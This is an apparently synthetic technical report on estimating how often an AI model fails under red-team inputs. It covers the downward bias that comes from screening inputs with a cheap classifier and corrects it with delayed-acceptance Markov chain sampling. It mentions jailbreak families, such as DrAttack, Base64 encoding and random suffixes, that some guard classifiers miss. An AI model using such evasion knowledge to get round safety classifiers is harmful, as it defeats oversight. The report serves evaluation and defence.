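# Screening red-team inputs with a cheap classifier: delayed acceptance and unbiased estimates of an AI model's failure rate

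## What failure rate is being estimated, and why is it costly?

Before they release an AI model, and often afterwards, developers want to know how often it misbehaves, for example by explaining how to make a poison or writing a security hole into a program. Measuring this means assembling inputs, running the model on them and judging the responses. Judging can be slow and most responses are harmless, so a fast classifier can save time by discarding unpromising inputs first, but it also discards some that would have produced real failures. Delayed acceptance, a technique from computational statistics, uses the classifier for a first test and then removes its influence in a second.

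Call the model under test the target model. Let x stand for an input, and let p(x), the input distribution, give the probability of each possible input. Let f(x) be the verdict of a careful review that counts as the truth: 1 if the target model fails on x, 0 if it does not. The failure rate, θ, is the probability that a random input from p(x) produces a failure:

θ = Pr[f(x) = 1], where x follows p(x).

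*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up the problem this way. "Failure" can mean any property that a stated procedure can check. For example, the Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* considers the event that a model writes buggy code. This could be defined as GPT-4 ending its answer with "yes" when shown the code and asked about bugs.

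The failure rate is undefined until the input distribution, p(x), is specified. A model may almost never fail on office correspondence but fail constantly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. The rate can also vary greatly with the wording of a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without any attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even a failure rate for Phi-4 on xenophobic requests alone therefore depends on how often each wording occurs.

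A second ambiguity is that most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same input may cause a failure on one run and not on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. The simplest way to keep f(x) at 0 or 1 is to count the random seed as part of x, so that each x gives only one response. θ is then the average elicitation probability of queries drawn from p(x).

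That average differs from the chance of at least one failure in many tries, and published figures often mix the two. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure counted a request as a success if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% figure used a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of failure per response has a 98% chance of at least one failure in 392. They recommend stating the distribution of requests, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack before treating the measured number as an estimate.

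### Searching for failures and counting them

Most red-teaming searches for flaws rather than estimating how often a model fails. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examine this definition in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, alongside six exercises at AI companies and a public hacking event. A tester who finds a working attack drops the attempts that failed and tries variations on the one that succeeded. This works well for finding flaws, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Feffer and colleagues note that some testers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. One exercise they reviewed produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, but even at that size, the share that succeeded mostly reflects what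 the testers chose to try.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*: a successful attack demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack works. Broadwater (2026) goes further in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, arguing that adaptive stress tests yield no interpretable failure frequency. Red-teaming is still worthwhile, because a single reproducible failure can be enough to justify a fix. But a developer who has fixed 50 failures still cannot tell from the search whether the remaining ones occur once in a thousand uses or once in a billion.

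The difference matters because models are used so often. Angell and colleagues point out that if users send a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average. Actual volumes are far larger. By July 2026, OpenAI counted more than one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each sent one query a day, the same rate would mean about a thousand harmful answers daily.

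Ordinary test sets are much too small to measure rates like these. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times. On a test set of 300 queries, both would most likely get a perfect score.

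Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use predicts the number of failures only if p(x) resembles actual use. For this reason, Jones and colleagues distinguish the distribution of test queries from that of deployment queries, then assume for their forecasts that the two are equal. No sampling method can justify that assumption. The rest of this report takes p(x) as given and covers how to estimate θ efficiently.

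### Three costs

Each data point requires producing an input, running the target model on it and reviewing the response. The share of time and money that each step takes varies greatly. Wu and Hilton studied small models and counted a failure when the model's top choice for the next word-piece was a particular one, which a computer can check instantly. They could therefore establish the true failure rates by running 2³² (over four billion) random inputs for each model and input distribution. But a chemist may need an hour to decide whether a synthesis route in a response would work.

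Using another language model as judge is common and falls between the two. Angell and colleagues expect better judges to need more computation and so make evaluation more expensive. Reviewing already limits evaluations in practice. Broadwater took 100 samples per prompt at the model's most predictable setting but only 20 at the most random one, partly to limit annotation costs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, budget separately for responses that need a label and for a cheap preliminary scan that needs none.

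A proxy, written g(x), is a classifier that takes little compute to run and whose score determines which inputs go on to the careful review. A proxy that uses only the input can discard it before the target model runs, which saves both the run and the review. A proxy that also uses the response saves only the review, because the target model has to run every time. Its task is easier, though, because it classifies an existing response instead of predicting one.

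Whether the proxy reads the input or the response matters when running the model is a large part of the cost. As a made-up example, suppose the proxy costs almost nothing and lets 5% of inputs through. If a run costs one cent and a review costs two dollars, the average cost per input falls from $2.01 to about 10 cents with a proxy that reads the input and 11 cents with one that reads the response, so the more accurate proxy is the better choice. Suppose instead that a run costs two dollars and a review costs one cent, as might happen with an agent that works for hours on a task whose outcome a script can check. A proxy that reads the input still lowers the average to about 10 cents, but one that reads the response leaves it at about two dollars because the model must still run on every input.

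### How many reviews plain sampling takes

The obvious way to estimate θ is to draw n inputs independently from p(x), review the model's response to each, and report the share that are failures. This estimate has a standard error of √(θ(1−θ)/n). For small θ, dividing by θ gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(nθ). Since nθ is the expected number of failures in the sample, precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At θ = 0.001, that means 100,000 reviews, which at two minutes each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

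| True failure rate | Reviews for a 10% relative standard error | Reviews without a failure for a 95% upper bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 million | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | about 3 million |

The last column covers the case where the reviewers find no failures. If the true rate is θ, the chance of zero failures in n reviews is (1−θ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nθ). That chance drops to 5% when nθ reaches 3, so after n reviews with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that θ is below about 3/n.

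An upper bound is useful, but it cannot rank two models that both show no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand responses per model typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. By the rule above, each failure rate was then below about 0.15%, which did not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand responses. This was feasible because a parser checked them, but it would not have been with human reviewers.

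### Unbiased, consistent and noisy

Suppose the failure rate θ is 0.001 and a team has the budget for 100 reviews. It estimates θ by reporting the share of reviews that find a failure. About nine times in ten, it will find none and report zero. Most of the other times, it will find one and report 1%, ten times the true rate. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that even with only 100 reviews per report, the reports average exactly 0.001 over many repetitions. But it is nearly useless here because its variance is so large. The reports have a standard deviation of about 0.003, three times the failure rate itself.

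A second team dislikes reporting zero, so it adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to its data. With 100 reviews, its estimates average about 0.011, about eleven times the true rate of 0.001. With a million reviews, they average 0.001001. This estimator is biased but consistent, because it approaches the true rate as the sample grows. A third team never sees half of the failures because an earlier step removes them. Its estimate approaches 0.0005 as it reviews more inputs, so its estimator is neither unbiased nor consistent.

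For a safety claim, the third team's problem is the worst of the three because its confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Large variance at least shows up as a wide interval when the interval is computed properly.

### Drawing from a better distribution

Plain sampling wastes reviews on inputs that were never likely to fail. Importance sampling draws from some other distribution, q(x), that favours suspicious inputs, and then weights each draw to undo the favouritism:

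θ = average over x from q(x) of [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The identity holds because multiplying by p(x)/q(x) cancels the q(x) in the average and leaves p(x) in its place. Suppose 1% of inputs concern chemistry, and the model fails on a tenth of those and on no others, so that θ is 0.001. If q(x) picks chemistry half the time, chemistry inputs are 50 times more common than under p(x), so each failure counts as 1/50. A thousand reviews will find about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 1/50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. This scheme needs about 1,900 reviews to reach a 10% relative error, compared with 100,000 for plain sampling.

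Gains like this depend on failures clustering where someone can find them. Kim and colleagues found strong clustering on templated arithmetic problems. For one model and template, 86% of the failures involved a single value of one variable. The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) gives some probability to every input that can occur and fail. If the example had left biology out of q(x), the estimate would have missed any failures there, however many inputs were reviewed. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing some of p(x) into q(x). Even an unbiased estimator may not give a useful answer. Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest events, importance samplers that are unbiased in principle often find no failing input and return zero.

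The ideal q(x) is the failure distribution, p(x)f(x)/θ, which is p(x) restricted to the inputs on which the target model fails. Every draw from it would be a failure with a weight of exactly θ, so one draw would be enough to find θ. But computing the weight requires θ, which is unknown. Here θ is a normalising constant, the total we divide p(x)f(x) by to make the probabilities add up to one.

We can draw from a distribution without knowing its normalising constant by using a Markov chain, which is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before. For example, suppose a chain has two states, A and B. It moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays put. In the long run it spends 75% of its time in A and 25% in B, wherever it began. This split is its stationary distribution. If the current state follows this distribution,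 so does the next one, because the probability of being in A and moving to B (0.75 × 0.1) equals the probability of being in B and moving to A (0.25 × 0.3).

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts from the desired distribution and builds a chain that has it as the stationary distribution, by proposing moves and accepting or rejecting each one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply it to a small model that writes children's stories. Each step cuts the current story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the new version or the old one, with odds that favour unusual text. They add that when the property of interest takes a lot of computation to evaluate, a correlated proxy that takes less may guide the chain better.

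The early states of such a chain depend on where it started, so Wu and Hilton, who use a similar chain to move through inputs, discard its first states. Neighbouring states also resemble each other, so a thousand steps usually give less information than a thousand independent draws.

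## What happens if only the inputs that pass the screen are reviewed?

The simplest way to use a proxy is as a gate. A team scores every input, sends those with high scores to exact review, treats the rest as harmless, and divides the number of confirmed failures by the total number of inputs. On average, this underestimates the failure rate by an amount that depends on the proxy's recall, which is the share of true failures it sends to review.

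An input adds to the count only if the target model fails on it and it also passes the proxy. The chance of both is

Pr[fails and passes] = Pr[fails] × Pr[passes, given that it fails].

The two factors on the right are θ and the recall, so on average

screened estimate = θ × recall.

This formula does not include the proxy's false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it lets through. Reviewing those inputs takes time but does not change the estimate, because reviewers discard them. Nobody reviews the rejected inputs, so any failures among them go uncounted. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the bias can therefore only be downward.

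Suppose 200 of 100,000 inputs make the target model fail, and the proxy has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Pass the proxy | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,156 | 97,844 | 100,000 |

The team reviews 2,156 inputs instead of 100,000, confirms 160 failures and reports a failure rate of 0.16%, but the true rate is 0.20%. The other 40 failures are among the rejected inputs. Only about one rejected input in 2,400 is a failure, so someone who checks the proxy by skimming a few hundred of them will probably find no failures.

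Running more inputs does not remove the bias. For 160 failures in 100,000 inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.135% to 0.185%. This already excludes the true rate, and more data would only narrow the interval.

Screening also weakens the evidence from finding no failures. Without a proxy, reviewing 3,000 inputs and finding no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on θ. If the 3,000 inputs first went through a proxy, the same result bounds only θ × recall. The bound on θ is then 0.25% if recall is 40%, and there is no useful bound if recall is unknown.

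The same data yield two other percentages that are easy to mistake for the failure rate. One is the share of survivors that fail, which is 160 out of 2,156, or 7.4%. This share is useful for planning, because reviewers find a failure about every 13 reviews instead of every 500. But it depends on the proxy as well as the target model. If the false positive rate were 0.5%, only 499 harmless inputs would get through and the share would be 24%, with no change in the target model.

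The other is the share of all inputs that the proxy flags, here 2.16%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the general formula for a classifier whose verdicts nobody checks:

measured rate = recall × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ).

When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the first. In the example, it makes up nearly all of the 2.16% estimate, which is almost eleven times the true rate. Reviewing the inputs that pass the screen removes the second term and leaves the first, so the estimate becomes too low, but by less than it was too high before.

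Using a proxy does not have to cause this bias. At Pinterest, the image-sharing site where Dobi and colleagues work, risk scores raise an item's chance of selection for labelling but never lower any item's chance to zero. When they made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

### Two models in the wrong order

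When a team compares the safety of two models, the bias cancels out if the proxy's recall is the same for both, but otherwise it can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A fails on 0.20% of inputs and the proxy's recall on those failures is 80%, while model B fails on 0.30% of inputs, in less recognisable ways, and the recall is 40%. The screened estimates are 0.16% for A and 0.12% for B, so B appears safer even though it fails 1.5 times as often. With these failure rates, the ranking is reversed whenever the recall for A is more than 1.5 times the recall for B.

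*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) contains a similar analysis for language models that judge two versions of a product. If the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors multiply the true difference by a common factor, which is sensitivity (recall) plus specificity (the share of negatives that the judge gets right) minus one. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor is 0.85, and dividing the measured difference by 0.85 restores the true one. Exact review of the inputs that pass the screen removes all false positives, so specificity is 1 and the factor equals the recall. If the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other, no common factor exists.

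### Dividing by a recall measured earlier

Since the screened estimate is θ times the recall, the obvious repair is to divide by the recall. In the running example, 0.16% ÷ 0.8 = 0.20%, which is correct. The difficulty is finding out that the recall is 0.8. The reviewed inputs cannot supply this number, because every failure among them passed the proxy and the recall therefore looks like 160 out of 160. The team has to borrow a figure from somewhere else, such as a public benchmark or last year's model. The repaired estimate is then, on average,

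θ × (actual recall ÷ borrowed recall).

If the team borrows 80% for both models above, it gets 0.20% for A, which is right, and 0.15% for B, which is half the true rate. The order is still wrong, because dividing both numbers by the same constant cannot change which is larger.

A proxy's recall is an average over the failures of one target model on one input distribution, so it can change even when the proxy doesn't. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast prompt classifier tested on three kinds of attack. At its default threshold, it caught all 60 prompts with a suffix of seemingly random text and all 100 prompts written in Base64, a way of encoding text. It caught none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. If a target model fails on all 220 prompts, the classifier's recall is 73%. If the developer then trains the model to resist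 the first two attacks, the only failures left are on the 60 DrAttack prompts. The recall and the screened estimate both fall to zero, although the classifier and the prompts are the same as before.

Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 let the classifier catch every DrAttack prompt, with no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts. But a team would already need some DrAttack prompts to know that the threshold was too high.

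Training the model tends to lower the proxy's recall because developers train on the failures they know about, and screened review finds only those that the proxy flags. Suppose training removes 150 of the 160 detected failures in the running example and none of the 40 missed ones. The screened estimate falls sixteenfold, from 0.16% to 0.01%, while the true rate falls fourfold, from 0.20% to 0.05%. Recall has dropped from 80% to 20%, so dividing the new screened estimate by the old recall gives 0.0125%, a quarter of the true rate.

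New attacks can lower recall just as sharply. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available classifiers on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop for any classifier was 6.5 points. The 33.8% is close to a recall, since 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, but the 91.0% is accuracy on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles likely to succeed, so a typical new attack may cause a smaller drop. Still, a team that divided by 0.91 when the actual recall was 0.34 would report about 37% of the true failure rate.

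Holding out a whole dataset from training gives a more realistic estimate of a classifier's recall than testing on more of the same data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this method to expose weak classifiers, but it warns against treating a good result as a guarantee, because new attack families, adaptive attackers and changes in user traffic can cause failures that the test misses.

There is direct evidence on borrowing error rates between models, from language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a set of human-labelled answers and then computing

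corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a specificity of 1, this is division by recall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when two models share one set of labels. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of two judges, it appeared 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Correcting with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the correction made a wrong ranking look more certain.

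Exact review would remove the part of this distortion that comes from the judges' false positives. But the instability is common. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), judge accuracy varied substantially with the judge and the model it graded. Intervals based on GPT-5.2's raw verdicts almost always contained the true rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro but never did for Qwen3-235B.

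Using a recall measured elsewhere assumes that recall stays fixed. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) links this assumption to the direction of causation. If a disease causes symptoms, it can become more common while its symptoms stay the same, so a test's recall should hold steady. If the words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, there is no such reason for recall to stay fixed. A target model's failures resemble the toxic comments, because the prompt causes the failure, and which prompts do so changes with each round of training.

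Wu and Resnick simulated the effect of choosing the wrong assumption. With a weak classifier, the estimate was 98% when the true share was 33%; with a strong one, it was 63% when the true share was 60%. A better classifier therefore leaves less room for error. If its recall is at least 95% for every model, no screened estimate is more than 5% too low on average. But a team would have to keep checking the recall, because the classifier can change too. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022.

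### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when a definitive test is too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. Before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, for example, doctors may use a PET scan to look for tumours elsewhere in the body. They can biopsy any spots that light up, but if none do, they have nothing to biopsy. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call the resulting error partial verification bias, also known as work-up bias.

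These studies usually aim to measure the screening test's accuracy, so the missing cases inflate its sensitivity instead of lowering a failure rate. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports on a study that did not biopsy men with low levels of a blood marker for prostate cancer, and acknowledges that this made its sensitivity estimates too high. An earlier trial had biopsied such men and found cancer in a substantial minority, but they differed in age and body mass index from the men in the study, which made it hard to use the trial's figure as a correction.

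Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. *Complex Screening for Congenital Cardiovascular Malformations*, by contrast, acknowledges the problem. It describes a programme that gave heart ultrasounds only to newborns with a positive screen, and it lists specificity, among other measures, as "not measurable in this design".

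Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. It applies the disease rate among patients with a negative screen who got the definitive test to all patients with a negative screen. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying these rates to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

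The correction assumes that among patients with the same scan result, chance alone decides who gets a biopsy. If doctors choose to biopsy the patients with normal scans who have worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsies will include too many cancers and the corrected sensitivity will be too low. The correction also needs enough confirmed misses to be stable. In the example, finding two cancers among the 40 instead of five would give a sensitivity of 77%, finding one would give 87%, and finding none would give 100%. A team that reviews only the inputs that pass the screen has no equivalent of the 40 biopsies, so it cannot apply the correction until it reviews a random sample of the rejected inputs.

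Giving the rejects a less reliable check instead can cause a different bias. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten the elbow were to get an X-ray, while those who could were to get a follow-up phone call. But 181 of those who could had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the share of patients in this group without a fracture fell below the 97% that the researchers had wanted. A team would risk the same error if experts reviewed the survivors, a language model checked the rejects, and the team added up the failures as if both methods were equally good at finding them.

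## How does delayed acceptance correct for a fallible screen?

A gate permanently loses the failures it rejects because no later step corrects for them. Delayed acceptance also uses a proxy to choose which inputs go to exact review, but it rejects partly at random, and a second test after each review cancels out the proxy's bias. It produces a long sample of failing inputs in which each failure eventually appears as often as it would have without the proxy.

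### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

Delayed acceptance is a version of Metropolis-Hastings, which builds a Markov chain with a chosen stationary distribution, π(x). The algorithm needs a starting state and a proposal rule, q(y|x), which gives the probability of suggesting y when the chain is at x. Each step then runs as follows, in the description by Lykkegaard, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Multilevel Delayed Acceptance MCMC*:

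1. Draw a candidate y from the proposal rule.
2. Compute the ratio r = π(y) q(x|y) / [π(x) q(y|x)].
3. Move to y with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x and count x again.

The π terms favour moves to more probable states. The q terms compensate for a proposal rule that suggests some states more often than others.

To get the earlier split of 75% in state A and 25% in state B, the chain proposes a switch to the other state at each step. From B the ratio is 3, so the chain always moves to A. From A the ratio is 1/3, so it moves to B a third of the time. Moves from A to B (0.75 × 1/3) are then as common as moves from B to A (0.25 × 1), so the split holds. The calculation uses only the ratio of 3 to 1, so the algorithm doesn't need the normalising constant. We must count a state again each time the chain stays there, because if we recorded only the moves, A and B would alternate and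 each would make up half the sample.

This equality of flows is called detailed balance. It requires that, for every pair of states,

π(x) × Pr[x moves to y] = π(y) × Pr[y moves to x].

A chain with this property has π as a stationary distribution.

Step 2 requires computing π(y) for every candidate, including the many that the chain will reject. Replacing π throughout with an approximation, π̂, that takes less compute would reduce this work. Fox, Nicholls and Muir Watt call this the naive algorithm in *Randomized-acceptance MCMC and the separation of chains* and warn that it does not generally sample from π. In red-teaming, it would produce a sample of inputs with high proxy scores, many of them harmless.

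### Screening first and correcting afterwards

Delayed acceptance grew out of conductivity imaging, which infers what is inside an object from voltages measured on its surface. Checking one candidate image exactly means solving a differential equation, which takes too long to do at every step of a Markov chain. In *Prior Modelling and Posterior sampling in Impedance Imaging*, Nicholls and Fox estimated the solution with a linear approximation and solved the equation only for candidates the chain had accepted. The steps they list include no second test after the exact solution, so an error in the estimate could affect which images the chain visits.

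The two-stage algorithm now in use comes from a 2005 paper by Christen and Fox. According to *Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* (2020), the 2005 paper formalised the proof of correctness for an idea that Fox and Nicholls introduced in 1997. Liu published a simpler version in 2001, the surrogate transition method, in which the approximation does not depend on the chain's current state. Fox, Cui and Neumayer (2020), in *Randomized Reduced Forward Models for Efficient Metropolis-Hastings MCMC*, note that other researchers rediscovered Liu's version in 2006 as preconditioned or two-step Metropolis-Hastings.

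Sherlock and Lee (2017), in *Variance bounding of delayed-acceptance kernels*, call the two stages screening and correction. The screening stage is an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings test with π̂ in place of π. A candidate passes with probability min(1, r₁), where

r₁ = π̂(y) q(x|y) / [π̂(x) q(y|x)].

If it doesn't pass, the chain stays at x and nobody has to evaluate π(y). If it passes, the correction stage evaluates π(y) and accepts the candidate with probability min(1, r₂), where

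r₂ = [π(y)/π̂(y)] / [π(x)/π̂(x)].

The fraction π(y)/π̂(y) measures how much the proxy undervalues y. Suppose the proxy's value for x is correct. If it gives y twice its true value, r₂ is 1/2 and the correction stage rejects half of the moves to y that pass the screen. If it gives y half its true value, r₂ is 2 and the correction stage accepts all of them. A proxy whose values are all off by the same factor, such as ten times too high, works as well as one with the right values, because the factor cancels in both ratios.

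To see why the two tests together give the right distribution, consider the following identity, which holds for any positive number a:

min(1, a) / min(1, 1/a) = a.

If a is at least 1, the top is 1 and the bottom is 1/a. If a is less than 1, the top is a and the bottom is 1. Banterle, Grazian and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerating Metropolis–Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance*, apply this identity to each stage. Swapping x and y turns r₁ into 1/r₁ and r₂ into 1/r₂, so

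Pr[accept y from x] / Pr[accept x from y] = [min(1, r₁) / min(1, 1/r₁)] × [min(1, r₂) / min(1, 1/r₂)] = r₁ × r₂.

In the product r₁ × r₂, every π̂ cancels, which leaves the original Metropolis-Hastings ratio r. Substituting its definition and multiplying out gives

π(x) q(y|x) Pr[accept y from x] = π(y) q(x|y) Pr[accept x from y].

This is detailed balance with respect to π. The argument requires π̂ to be positive, because the ratios divide by it, but doesn't require it to be accurate.

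### Screening for failures

In red-teaming, we want the failure distribution, which is proportional to p(x)f(x). The natural approximation is proportional to p(x)g(x), where g(x) is a positive score from the proxy.

The formulas become much simpler if the proposal rule is reversible with respect to p(x), meaning that p(x)q(y|x) = p(y)q(x|y). Drawing a fresh input from p(x) each step satisfies this condition, because both sides are then p(x)p(y). Some proposals that change only part of the input also satisfy it. For example, if p(x) is a language model that writes prompts of a fixed length, we can cut the current prompt at a random point and have the same model write a new ending.

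With such a rule, p and q cancel out of the screening ratio, leaving r₁ = g(y)/g(x). The chain has to start at a known failure, so f(x) is 1 and the correction ratio is r₂ = f(y) × g(x)/g(y). Each step is now simple:

1. Propose an input y and send it to exact review with probability min(1, g(y)/g(x)).
2. If y turns out to be harmless, stay at x.
3. If y is a failure, move to it with probability min(1, g(x)/g(y)). Otherwise stay at x.

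Whenever the chain stays at x, x counts again in the sample. Since the chain never moves to a harmless input, every input in the sample is a confirmed failure.

For a move between two failures, at least one of the two probabilities is 1, and their product is the smaller score divided by the larger. The product is the same in both directions, so the proxy makes moves between the two failures less frequent without changing their relative share of the samples in the long run. The table shows this for one failure that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.01.

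| Current failure | Candidate | Chance of review | Chance of acceptance after review | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.9 | Failure scoring 0.01 | 1.1% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Scores 0.01 | Failure scoring 0.9 | 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Scores 0.9 | Harmless, scoring 0.01 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Scores 0.01 | Harmless, scoring 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose these are the only two failures, they are equally likely under p(x), and each step proposes a move from one to the other. The chain then stays at each for 90 steps on average, so each correctly makes up half of the sample. A gate that discards inputs scoring below 0.5 would never find the failure that scores 0.01.

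But the two failures require very different amounts of review. During 90 steps at the high-scoring failure, the screen stops about 89 candidates and the team reviews one. During 90 steps at the low-scoring failure, every candidate passes the screen, so the team reviews all 90, and the chain rejects 89 of the failures they confirm. With only two failures, the team could reuse an earlier verdict, but in a real test most candidates would be new inputs. At the low-scoring failure, the screen also lets through any harmless input that scores above 0.01, so it saves almost no work.

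Much of this waste is avoidable when the verdict can only be yes or no. In *Accelerating delayed-acceptance Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Wiqvist, Picchini and colleagues (2018) draw the random number for the correction stage before computing the candidate's true value, and sometimes use it to reject the candidate immediately. This early rejection is correct if the candidate's true value is no higher than the current state's. They have to guess whether it is, which makes their algorithm approximate. Red-teaming requires no guess, because f(x) is already 1 and f(y) cannot be higher. If g(x)/g(y) is 0.011 and the random number is 0.4, the chain will reject y whatever the reviewer finds, so the team can skip the review without changing the sample. In the example, this would cut the 90 reviews at the low-scoring failure to about one, though the chain would still need 90 steps to leave.

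### What happens without the division

The correction stage sometimes refuses a failure that an expert has just confirmed, which may seem perverse. A team could easily make the mistake of accepting all confirmed failures, but this would leave the proxy out of the correction stage and make the chain sample from the wrong distribution.

In the two-failure example, a chain with this error still takes 90 steps on average to leave the high-scoring failure, because the screen rarely passes the low-scoring one. But it leaves the low-scoring failure after one step. The high-scoring failure therefore makes up 90/91 of the sample (98.9%) instead of half. With more failures, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to p(x)f(x)g(x), so each failure appears in proportion to its probability times its proxy score.

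The same thing happens outside red-teaming. Suppose the proposal rule is symmetric, so that q(y|x) = q(x|y), and the second stage tests π(y)/π(x) without dividing by the proxy's ratio. By the identity above, the acceptance probabilities in the two directions have the ratio

π(y)π̂(y) / [π(x)π̂(x)].

Metropolis-Hastings would require this for a chain that samples from π × π̂. The proxy's scores determine which candidates are evaluated, and they also remain as a factor in the final distribution.

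This mistake is hard to notice because every item in the sample is a real failure. A developer who used the sample to decide what to fix would think the failures the classifier recognises were the main problem. A simple test can detect the error in code. Banterle and colleagues prove that for any chain of this kind in detailed balance with π, the acceptance probabilities in the two directions must have the ratio r. If the proposal rule is reversible with respect to p(x), r equals 1 for any two failures, so the program should give the same overall probability of accepting a move from x to y as from y to x.

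A team that discovers the mistake afterwards can still correct its sample by weighting each recorded failure by 1/g(x). In the example, the high-scoring failure appears 90 times for every time the low-scoring one appears. The weighted totals are 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, which restores the even split.

### Adding more screening

A team may have several ways of checking an input, such as a keyword filter, a language model as judge and a human expert. Delayed acceptance can use all of them in order of cost. Call the filter's score g₁ and the judge's score g₂. With a proposal rule that is reversible with respect to p(x), the three tests use the ratios

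g₁(y)/g₁(x),

[g₂(y)/g₁(y)] / [g₂(x)/g₁(x)], and

[f(y)/g₂(y)] / [f(x)/g₂(x)].

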